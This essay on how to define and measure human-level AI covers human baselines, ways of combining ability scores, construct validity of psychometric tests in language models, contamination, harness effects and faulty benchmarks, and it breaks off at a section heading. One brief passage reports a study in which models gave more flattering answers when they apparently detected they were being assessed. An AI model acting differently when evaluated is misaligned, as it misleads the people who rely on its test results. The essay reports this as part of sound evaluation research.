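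Pay affects how hard people try. In both ARC Prize studies, participants received well over $100 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each puzzle or game they solved. As the forum post points out, participants earn the most in a fixed time by giving up quickly on hard problems. If a player has an even chance of finishing a difficult game in another 20 minutes, staying is worth $2.50 on average. Playing two easier games, each taking eight minutes with an 80 per cent chance of success, is worth $8 on average. Some participants in the ARC-AGI-3 study skipped from game to game like this. The researchers excluded their sessions because they thought these participants had misunderstood the incentives, but the participants may have understood them.

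Many other players also gave up early. They could spend 20 minutes on a game before staff asked them to finish, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. Some of those players might have succeeded with more patience or a larger reward. An AI system never gets bored, so part of the difference in scores may reflect persistence rather than ability. Whether persistence should count depends on the forecast. An employer cares how people perform with their usual motivation, but a psychologist studying the limits of human reasoning would want everyone to try their hardest.

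Even the definition of an attempt can change the human score. For ARC-AGI-2, looking at a task for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, which lowered the score because people who looked briefly at a puzzle and skipped it were counted as failing. For ARC-AGI-3, an attempt required more than 30 actions, which raised the score by excluding people who gave up sooner.

People who drop out cause a similar problem. In the crowd-worker study, 242 of the 946 participants in the evaluation group left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the average would have been 55.9 per cent if the dropouts had failed all their remaining tasks, and 68.9 per cent if they had solved them all. An AI system that scored 60 per cent would be above the human average on the first assumption and below it on the second. Neither extreme is realistic, but publishing the range is much better than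 silently ignoring the dropouts.

Recruitment probably matters less for these puzzles than for most tests. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance on ARC-AGI-2 and participants' occupation, programming skill or mathematical background. The result would surely be different for a test of vocabulary or law. The finding also covers only people willing to spend 90 minutes solving puzzles at a test centre, and they may differ from everyone else in ways that a survey about their jobs doesn't measure.

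### What a published human baseline should report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. Its rules for human baselines would suit almost any test. Developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also give the human scores, the resources people could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement.

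One of its rules is that a developer should justify using a human figure that is neither an average nor the same measure as the AI figure. ARC-AGI-2's human figure of 100 per cent is neither, so under this rule the leaderboard would need to include a reason for comparing a system's score with the combined successes of a panel.

Developers do not yet fully meet the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against it. All three included several of the recommended details about their tests, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none. The sample is small and covers one field, but these were tests of possible help with weapons, where developers had more reason than usual to be careful.

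Under the standard, developers should disclose which tools people had, but it doesn't specify which tools people should have. Burnell and colleagues would give people and systems the same tools. Morris and colleagues think the right choice may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a person whose car has modern driver-assistance features, because that is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, a forecast about replacing accountants should compare the system with accountants who use spreadsheets and perhaps AI tools.

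### Specifying the group in a forecast

A forecaster can settle most of these matters in advance by working through the following steps:

1. Choose people who suit the purpose of the forecast. For a forecast about jobs, that means people who do the job. For one about general ability, it means a broad sample of adults.
2. Give the country, age range, education or experience, sample size and method of recruitment.
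3. Choose one statistic and calculate it in the same way for people and for the system. If the system's score is an average over tasks, use the average person's score on those tasks.
4. Give both sides the same instructions, tools and number of attempts, and state the time limit and the pay.
5. Decide beforehand what counts as an attempt and how to treat dropouts and people who barely try.
6. Fix the tasks before measuring the baseline, or measure it with people who played no part in selecting them.
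7. Say how far above the human score the system must be, given the uncertainty in both.

For example, a question about general reasoning might compare a system with 1,000 American adults aged 25 to 64 who finished high school, recruited to match the census. Each person would be paid a flat fee to try 20 new puzzles drawn at random from a fixed set of 200, with two attempts and ten minutes for each puzzle. The answer would be yes if the system's average score on all 200 puzzles was higher than the average person's, with the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference entirely above zero.

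## Combining the scores into a verdict

After choosing the abilities, the tests and the comparison group, a forecaster still needs a rule for turning ten scores into a yes or a no, and two reasonable rules can lead to opposite verdicts on the same system.

GPT-5's ten scores on the Hendrycks battery, as shares of full marks, are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The zero is for long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean is 0.57, which is the published total. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0 because one of the scores is 0. Using the lowest score as the total also gives 0. GPT-5 was therefore more than halfway to AGI by the arithmetic mean, but at zero by the other two rules.

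### A family of averages

All three rules belong to one family, the generalised mean. For n scores s₁ to sₙ and a chosen number p,

M_p = [(s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

When p is 1, the power mean is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean when p is −1, and approaches the lowest score as p goes to negative infinity. For a system with two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, these four rules give 0.5, 0.4, 0.32 and 0.2.

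The choice of p determines how much a high score in one ability can make up for a low score in another. Under the arithmetic mean, gaining ten points in mathematics makes up for losing ten in memory. Under the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another. If only the lowest score counts, higher scores in other abilities can't make up for it.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but are uneasy about it. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. That comparison supports a lower p than theirs. They also warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall with a zero for memory storage, a form of "amnesia" that would severely limit what it could do.

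### The coherence-based score

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati avoids choosing a single p by averaging over a range of them:

coherence score = ½ × ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, because reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory. His rules for combining the scores range from generous to strict, but none comes close to using the lowest score alone, which would ignore all progress in other areas.

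Fourati used the first version of GPT-5's profile, which totals 58 per cent. The generalised mean falls from 58 at p = 1 to 50 at p = 0.5, 16 at p = 0, and about 0 at p = −0.5 and p = −1. The average over the whole range of p is 24 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-4. The current GPT-5 profile, which totals 57, gives an average of 23.

The geometric mean of 16 should strictly be 0, because some scores are zero. Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one-millionth of full marks to stop the formula from breaking down. The result depends heavily on the size of this floor. On the current profile, a floor of one-millionth gives a geometric mean of 15 per cent, and one-hundredth gives 39 per cent.

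The table applies the rules to GPT-5 and some hypothetical systems, in per cent. Only the last column uses Fourati's floor.

| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-5 with 1 of the 10 points for memory storage | 58 | 49 | 10 | 48 |
| GPT-5 with 3 of the 10 points for memory storage | 60 | 54 | 30 | 54 |
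| Full marks for everything except storage, which is 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| 57 per cent on every ability | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |

The third row shows a change that Fourati considers for a future model. Three more points for memory raise the coherence score by 31 points, while the same gain in visual processing would raise it by only about one. A developer who wanted a higher coherence score would therefore work on the worst weakness first.

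The second row is less reassuring, because a single storage point would raise the ordinary total from 57 to 58 but more than double the coherence score. That point might depend on whether the grader counts a chatbot's saved notes as part of the system. The coherence score is so sensitive to the lowest result that a mistake in grading it can change the coherence score a lot.

The range of p is another free choice. When a system has a score of zero, values of p below 0 add almost nothing, so extending the range downwards lowers the result. Averaging from −3 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 12 per cent.

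Fourati supports the coherence score by noting that GPT-5's 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to its results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 10 to 18 per cent depending on the version. This is weak evidence because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. Within about a year the best systems were scoring 85 per cent on those puzzles, whereas a system with no memory storage can't get above 38 per cent on the coherence score, however good it is at everything else.

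### What counts as one weakness

The result of any strict rule depends on how finely the list divides the mind. DeepMind's taxonomy treats memory as one faculty. If we likewise merge storage and retrieval in the Hendrycks battery, GPT-5 gets four points out of 20 for memory, and its geometric mean over the resulting nine abilities is 54 per cent instead of 0.

Dividing abilities more finely has the opposite effect. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean to the narrower skills within each ability, GPT-5's score fell from 70 to 19 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning and from 60 to about 1 per cent for auditory processing. He concludes that even 24 per cent is optimistic. But if someone kept dividing, most people would eventually score zero on some skill too, perhaps on keeping track of two streams of sounds and pictures at once.

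A more serious problem is that these formulas treat all abilities alike. Suppose a deaf woman gets full marks on everything except auditory processing, where she gets zero. Her scores follow the same pattern as the fourth row of the table, so her coherence score is 38 per cent, the same as a machine that can't form lasting memories. Yet she clearly has human-level intelligence. A rule that separates the two cases has to specify which abilities are essential, and an averaging formula can't determine that.

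The evidence that human abilities are correlated doesn't settle how to combine the scores either, because it doesn't show how much a person or machine can do when one ability is missing. That depends on the task. A system without lasting memory can translate a letter well, but it would be a poor family doctor.

### Above the median on everything

Another approach is to drop averages and require a system to beat the median person on every ability, which is the median profile that Burnell and colleagues describe. Only about one person in 11 would meet this standard, according to a short calculation that assumes the usual correlation between human abilities.

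If the ten abilities were unrelated, a person would have a one-in-two chance of being above the median on each, and a chance of (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, of being above it on all ten. Human abilities are related, which helps. Suppose that scores follow bell curves and every pair correlates at 0.5. We can then write a person's score on ability i, measured from the median, as

Xᵢ = (G + Eᵢ) / √2

G is the part that all ten scores share, and Eᵢ is the part specific to one ability. All eleven parts are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Any two scores correlate at 0.5 because half of each score's variance comes from G.

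The person is above every median if G + Eᵢ is positive for all ten abilities, which means that −G is smaller than every Eᵢ. A bell curve is symmetrical, so −G is one more draw from the same curve. Each of the eleven draws is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance that −G is the smallest is 1 in 11.

Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant Probabilities and the Attainment of Maxima on a Vertex*, give a formula, due to Steck, for other correlations. For n abilities that all correlate at ρ, the chance is the average value of Φ(Z√(ρ/(1 − ρ)))^n, where Z is a draw from the bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. For ten abilities, this gives:

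| Correlation between abilities | People above the median on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 27 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 |

At the usual correlation, the rule would exclude about 91 per cent of the people whose abilities it is meant to represent. Only about one person in 100,000 would meet the stricter DeepMind profile, which requires the 99th percentile on all ten faculties.

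Burnell and colleagues write that a system above every median can match at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half it beats at reasoning is not the same half it beats at attention. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would beat only one person in 11 on all of them at once.

To describe a typical adult, a definition has to set a much lower bar on each ability. With correlations of 0.5 between abilities, half of all people would clear all ten bars if each were set at about the 14th percentile. A forecaster could also allow some failures. In the same model, every count from zero to ten abilities above the median is equally common, so being above it on exactly seven is as common as being above it on all ten.

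Psychologists who test patients already face this problem. In *Examining Test-Retest Reliability and Reliable Change for Cognition Endpoints*, a study of a test battery for brain injuries, 39.7 per cent of the community comparison group had at least one score in the bottom 5 per cent. *Cognitive Impairment in Late-Life Depression* reports that between 9.4 and 17.6 per cent of healthy older people had such a score within any one area, such as memory. Clinicians who treated every low score as a sign of illness would misdiagnose many healthy people.

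*Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery* recommends judging a set of scores by how often healthy people get that many low ones. The same check would suit AI systems if it also accounted for how low the scores are, since many people have a poor memory but hardly anyone is unable to store anything new.

### Measurement error near a threshold

Some low scores don't reflect low ability. *Results of scoping review do not support mild traumatic brain injury* lists lapses of attention, distractions, misunderstood instructions and low motivation among the reasons a healthy person might do badly on a test. AI systems have a similar problem, since the same model can give different answers to the same question.

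These errors matter much more when a rule has ten conditions. Suppose a system is truly a little above the human median on every ability, and each test has a 90 per cent chance of showing it. If the errors are independent, the system passes all ten only 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, it needs a 99.5 per cent chance on each test. On an IQ-style scale with a standard error of 3 points, it would have to be nearly 8 points above each median, at about the 70th percentile, even though the rule sets the threshold at the median.

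Repeated testing has the opposite effect. A developer that tested five equally good versions of this system would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one passing. A forecaster can prevent this by stating in advance how many attempts count. More attempts would not fix a badly designed test, however, because its faults would affect every version in the same way.

Averages are much steadier. If ten scores each have an independent standard error of 3 points, their mean has a standard error of just under 1 point. This steadiness is the best practical argument for the arithmetic mean, and it applies even if we think weaknesses should count for more.

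### Whose values the weights express

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that equal weights are only one choice, and other weights can change the total a great deal. Suppose an editor gives 20 per cent each to knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, and divides the other 20 per cent equally among the remaining six abilities. GPT-5 then scores 79 per cent. A carer choosing a companion for a housebound patient might instead give 20 per cent each to working memory, storage, retrieval and vision, and divide the rest equally among the other six. GPT-5 would then score 39 per cent.

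Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that no expert can settle such a choice on technical grounds. Intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling behaviour intelligent implies that it is valuable, so anyone who chooses and ranks the abilities is also deciding what is valuable. They also point out that people are good at different things, so even requiring breadth is a choice.

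In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved "the most important parts of AGI". The models of the time were unreliable at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, so they were implicitly treating these abilities as less important, and they didn't explain why. Other researchers consider arithmetic and logic essential, so the two sides could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model has reached AGI.

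In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) call the mistake of treating such choices as purely technical "Presuming Value-Neutrality". They count Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an instance. Its weights come from program length and not from anyone's opinion of what matters, but someone still had to choose simplicity as the standard. They want researchers to give up AGI as the field's main goal and pursue several more specific ones.

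A weighted total can still be useful, even though the argument about weights is right. Governments choose weights for price indices too, and people can still agree on whether the index has risen. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask people to state their value judgements openly, and don't regard such judgements as a flaw in themselves. For a forecast, this means saying whose purpose the weights serve and fixing the weights before the scores come in. Otherwise, people can defend the weights or propose others depending on whether they like the result.

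### When to leave out the total

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole cognitive profile, not just the total. Fourati likewise accepts that no single number, including his own, can fully capture general intelligence. There are several situations in which it is better to give no total at all:

- One score is close to zero and nobody knows how much that weakness matters for the task in question.
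- Readers will use the results for different purposes, as the editor and the carer would.
- The scores are in different units, such as percentiles for some abilities and marks out of ten for others.
- Reasonable changes to the weights, the rule or the list of abilities would reverse the conclusion.

The last condition is easy to check, and some totals meet it. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, and higher on seven. It will therefore have the higher weighted average as long as no weight is negative and at least one of those seven abilities has a positive weight. But the claim that GPT-5 is 57 per cent of the way to a well-educated adult depends on the weights chosen.

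## Checking that human tests measure the same thing in machines

Every rule for combining scores assumes that each test measures the ability it is named after. If a memory test measures memory in people but something else in a language model, the total will be misleading however carefully the weights are chosen. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares this mistake to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so the number doesn't mean what it would for a person.

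In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave any evidence of their benchmark's construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Problems with validity can be hard to spot. AIME, an American mathematics contest also used as an AI benchmark, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model with a high score may still fail at the same kind of problem with larger numbers.

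### When equal scores mean equal ability

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. A mathematics exam in English lacks this property if some pupils read English poorly, because they will get lower marks than pupils who are equally good at mathematics but read English well.

Sühr and colleagues describe the answer to each test item with a simple equation:

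score = α + λ × ability + noise

Here α is the average score of someone with zero ability, and the loading λ is how much the score rises per unit of ability. Full invariance requires α, λ and the noise to be the same in both groups.

Suppose people's scores on a 100-question test equal their ability, so α is 0 and λ is 1. A model has memorised the answers to 60 of the questions and has to work out the other 40, so its score is 60 + 0.4 × ability. If a person and the model both score 80, the person's ability is 80 but the model's is only 50.

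A weaker form of invariance requires only λ to match. A five-point gap between two models then reflects the same difference in ability as a five-point gap between two people, but a model and a person with equal scores may still differ in ability. Claims about human-level AI need the stronger form, because they compare a machine's level with a person's.

### Personality tests in language models

Most of the published checks use questionnaires about personality or attitudes, for which psychologists already know which human answers go together. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times. One item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 0.60², or 36 per cent, of the variation in answers. In GPT-4 the loading was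 0.25, so the trait explained only 6 per cent. The item's loading on neuroticism was almost as high, at 0.24.

One weakness of this comparison is that the 470 people differ from one another, while the 100 runs come from a single model whose answers vary because it picks its words partly at random. The researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 never varied its answer, and they accept that treating one model as a population is disputable. The result is still a good reason not to use this test on GPT-4, but it provides little evidence about whether models differ from one another in anything like personality.

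Average scores can hide the problem. Answers run from 1 to 5, and the questionnaire reverses the scoring of some items, so agreeing with "is often quiet" would lower the score for extraversion. If half the items are reversed, a program that always answers 4 scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. Human averages in one sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the program's average would look normal even though it ignored the questions.

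Real models show milder versions of this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, an effect of up to 1.5 points on the scale. It also cites a study in which models gave more flattering answers as they answered more questions, apparently because they detected that they were being assessed. This effect was stronger in more capable models.

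Studies of other questionnaires have mostly found a poor match too. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) gave five models a questionnaire about how students manage their own learning and checked whether the answers grouped together as human answers usually do. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually look for at least 0.90, the models scored between 0.71 and 0.83. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and some correlated negatively with behaviour.

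The most informative of these studies may be *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for human survey respondents, because it compares the results with chance. It measures how closely the pattern of loadings in a model's answers resembles the human pattern, with 1 as a perfect match:

| Questionnaire | Average match with people | Match expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 |
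| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 |

The second questionnaire has the higher match but provides much weaker evidence, because random patterns resemble the human one almost as closely. Ten models did no better than chance on it, including one with a match of 0.856. On the work performance questionnaire, all 30 models with stable results beat chance. So a model's answers can show the same structure as human answers, but researchers have to check this for each test.

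The audit also found that, on average across 37 models, 67 per cent of the pairs of subscales meant to measure different things were too alike to tell apart, compared with a third of the pairs in people. The general factor was stronger in the models than in people on all four questionnaires.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cautions that a poor fit may come from the method rather than from the model lacking the trait. When researchers analysed models' values from freely written text instead of multiple-choice answers, they largely recovered a well-known human pattern of values. Questionnaires also ask respondents to describe themselves, while arithmetic tests don't, so we can't assume that the failures above apply to tests of ability.

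### Psychology experiments turned into text

The closest check for ability is *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which converted 13 classic psychology experiments into text, gave them to 54 openly available models, and compared the results with published human data.

In some cases, converting a test to text changed what it measured. In a standard test of verbal learning, the examiner reads out the same 16 words several times. People recalled 7.2 words on the first round and gained about 1.5 per round. The models recalled 13.5 words on the first round and did not improve, because the list stayed in front of them as text. For a model that can see the whole list, the task measures something closer to copying than learning, so a model could outscore people on it without being able to learn anything.

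In other cases the task stayed closer to the original, but people's and models' errors differed. In the Stroop test, people name a colour while ignoring a word that names a different one. This conflict lowered people's accuracy from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent and the models' from 92.6 to 55.5 per cent. Both groups did worse, so a researcher who looked only at the direction of the effect would call the models human-like. The gap between models and people was much smaller for the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, with no reliable difference remaining.

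Results also depend on how a question is asked. When asked how confident they were, models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones less well than people did, scoring 0.57 against 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But in the 41 models for which the researchers could read the probabilities behind the chosen words, those probabilities scored 0.76, so the models contained information about their likely errors that their stated confidence did not reflect. When Hou and colleagues let the models bet on their answers, 37 of the 54 always chose the same stake. One of these was right 86.7 per cent of the time but always bet low. A rerun suggested that such models mostly preferred a particular label.

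Finally, Hou and colleagues tested whether the categories psychologists use to group tasks, such as working memory and metacognition, also apply to models. If they do, a model's score on one memory task should help to predict its score on another, beyond what its general level predicts. Adding the categories cut the prediction error by only 3 per cent, which could easily be chance, and about 15 per cent of all possible random groupings did at least as well. In simulated data with groups as distinct as those in people, the true grouping nearly always stood out from the random ones, so the method should have been able to detect such groups in models.

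This is a problem for a cognitive profile, which assumes that a few tasks can represent a whole faculty. But the study doesn't show that abilities are organised differently in people and models. The human grouping was stronger on the five tasks that the same people took, but the difference was within the margin of error. No people took the text versions, and the study included no closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

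Two other studies suggest that human categories of ability transfer badly to language models. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) looked at models with under 10 billion parameters and found that abilities that are similar in people aren't necessarily related in models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the standard methods for extracting abilities from benchmark scores often measure a model's size instead. He proposed a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and scores depend on both abilities and measurement error. It predicted scores on new benchmarks better than the usual scaling methods.

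### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination, the most familiar reason a high score can be misleading, means that a model's training data included the test questions or very similar ones. Developers can cause it unintentionally because training data includes much of the public internet.

One check is to reword the questions or change details that shouldn't matter. If a model can work out how many apples Anna has left but fails when the name is changed to Omar, it was probably relying on a remembered example. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems drastically changed scores. Another check is to write new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on a new set of problems similar to GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, and think contamination is the likely reason.

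A lower score on a new version of a test does not prove contamination, since the new questions may just be harder. Sühr and colleagues note that image-recognition models' scores changed when researchers rebuilt two famous test sets, although the ranking of the models held. Giving both versions to people helps to show how much of a drop comes from harder questions. If a model falls from 90 to 78 per cent and people fall from 70 to 65, about five of the model's 12 lost points probably reflect harder questions, and the other seven need another explanation.

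Keeping the questions private prevents direct memorisation, but Chollet and colleagues think it is no longer enough. They argue that a reasoning model trained on many public puzzles can now overfit to the private ones if the two sets are similar enough. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles reach a model as grids of digits, and their test software mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those digits, so ARC material must have been well represented in its training. Chollet and colleagues think overfitting raised the scores, but they can't say by how much or whether developers did it on purpose.

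This kind of overfitting is harder to judge than memorisation, because people also practise on past papers, and solving a new puzzle after seeing hundreds of others takes some ability. But the test was meant to show how well a system handles something unfamiliar, and the format is no longer unfamiliar to a system that has practised it. Rewording the puzzles wouldn't reveal the problem, because the system can solve the reworded ones too.

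### One model, one day, two scores

Even a fresh, private test gives different results depending on what counts as the system. On ARC-AGI-3, the set of video games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

In the Standard harness, the model can keep notes for itself throughout a game. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories to fit the context window. The higher-scoring setup also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

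TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent in that harness, which is still an eightfold increase.

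OpenAI had argued for the adapter's features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company wrote that its staff were puzzled by Sol's low scores, since the model had solved old problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. No leading model had got past the first level of one ARC game with the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed histories.

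The argument for testing the bare model, or at least giving every model the same simple harness, is that the score then depends on the model and not on the engineering around it. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system because its components may not be separable. The brain also has specialised parts, and we don't remove a person's memory to test their reasoning.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. The human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, while a model in the Standard harness keeps only its notes between moves and loses its reasoning. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, because the adapter relies on features that each company designs for itself.

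The type of help matters as well. Retained reasoning is useful for almost any long task, but the harness that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent was specific to that kind of puzzle, according to Chollet and colleagues. It also raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. Such gains partly reflect the engineers' understanding of the puzzles, and a user with a different problem wouldn't get them.

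### Mistakes in the answer key

Some tests contain errors. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 contains the research-level ones. Epoch AI's June 2026 page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all the problems. If all of those errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 per cent on the original version. Some errors were presumably less serious, so the highest possible score was probably above that.

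In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real software bugs, and automatic tests check their solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 per cent of the benchmark. At least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. Faults are probably rarer in the other problems, because OpenAI chose the ones where faults were most likely.

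The same audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This contamination raises scores while errors in the tests lower them, so a benchmark with both faults can still produce a believable score. The two faults can also interact. If a test wrongly requires a function name that the task never mentions, a model that hasn't seen the original fix will usually fail, but one that remembers it may pass. Near the ceiling of such a benchmark, a higher score can therefore reflect better recall rather than programming skill.

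### From a few per cent to the ceiling in 16 months

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Recent benchmarks have reached this point very quickly, even though their designers meant them to be hard.

| Test | Early best score | Score in September 2026 | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95% | 16 months |
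| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% | 6 months |

The FrontierMath figures in QbitAI's September 2026 article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* come from two versions of the test, but correcting the errors in the original explains little of the rise. If 42 per cent of the original problems were unusable and the early models solved 5 per cent of the total, they solved at most about 9 per cent of the sound ones.

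In mathematics, systems that score well on tests also seem to have the ability being tested. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra also helped solve old problems. These are a developer's claims about its own products, but mathematicians can check a proof, and a new proof can't be copied from a leaked answer key. FrontierMath is narrow, though. Its problems have definite answers, so it doesn't test whether a system can choose a worthwhile question. Saturating it is better evidence that a system can solve problems than that it can do a mathematician's job.

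ARC-AGI-2 was meant to indicate a broader ability to work out an unfamiliar task from a few examples. By the end of 2025, the best systems roughly matched the average human tester on it. ARC-AGI-3 relies on the same basic knowledge of objects and numbers but uses a new format, and in March 2026 no system scored above 0.5 per cent. A person who was good at ARC-AGI-2's puzzles would be very unlikely to do so badly at ARC-AGI-3's games. Part of the gap came from the harness, as OpenAI's experiment showed, and part from scoring that penalises wasted moves. Even so, the systems had matched people on ARC-AGI-2 without gaining the general ability it was supposed to indicate.

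Six months later the gap had mostly closed. Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, in a comment on OpenAI's launch page, called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize observed that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them, which looks much more like the intended ability than recall does. The sceptical reading of ARC-AGI-2 was therefore right in March but would have been a poor basis for predicting September's results. However, developers may have trained hard on similar games once the format was public.

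AI has improved more slowly at real work. In October, OpenAI's agents still completed only 35 per cent of its longer research tasks without help. When AI saturates a test, Chollet and colleagues build a new one. They would accept that AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is more demanding than a high score on any single benchmark, and developers can't train for it in advance. But it depends on how hard people look for such tasks, and a lack of funding could also explain why no new ones appear.

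### If only performance matters

A functionalist, who defines a mind by what it does rather than how it works inside, may consider much of this irrelevant. Aeroplanes really fly, even though they don't flap their wings. If a system does everything that a competent accountant does, it makes no practical difference whether its abilities group together as human abilities do. Burnell and colleagues take a similar view of their ten faculties.

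This is a good answer to the complaint that machines reach their results differently from humans. It also covers many harness effects, since a customer who always gets the model with its memory software has no reason to care how the model would do alone. If the product includes the same features, the adapter's 99.9 per cent is the relevant score.

It does not help with contamination or faulty tests, because in both cases the score is an inaccurate measure of performance itself. A model that has memorised the answers will do worse on new questions, and a functionalist should care about that too.

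It is harder to justify generalizing from tasks in the test to tasks outside it. People who pass a bar exam can usually do many things that the exam doesn't test, and they know not to invent cases. We can infer this from their exam results because these abilities go together in people. Sühr and colleagues point out that language models have taken the bar exam, and that a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up. Without evidence that the same abilities go together in models, a model's exam result supports only claims about how it performs on exams of that kind.

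A functionalist can avoid the inference by directly testing the performance that matters. To find out whether a system can replace a bookkeeper, a firm could give it 500 jobs drawn at random from last month's work, which it can't have seen, and have bookkeepers check the results without knowing who did them. The firm would not need to assume that bookkeeping skill is the same thing in a person and a machine. But the result would apply only to bookkeeping, and "human-level" covers far more kinds of work than anyone can sample this way.

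## Writing the forecast question and settling it

A forecaster who has chosen the abilities, the comparison group and the scoring rule still has to word the question, and a seemingly harmless change in wording can move the answers by decades. The clearest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals.

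### Tasks, occupations and a gap of half a century

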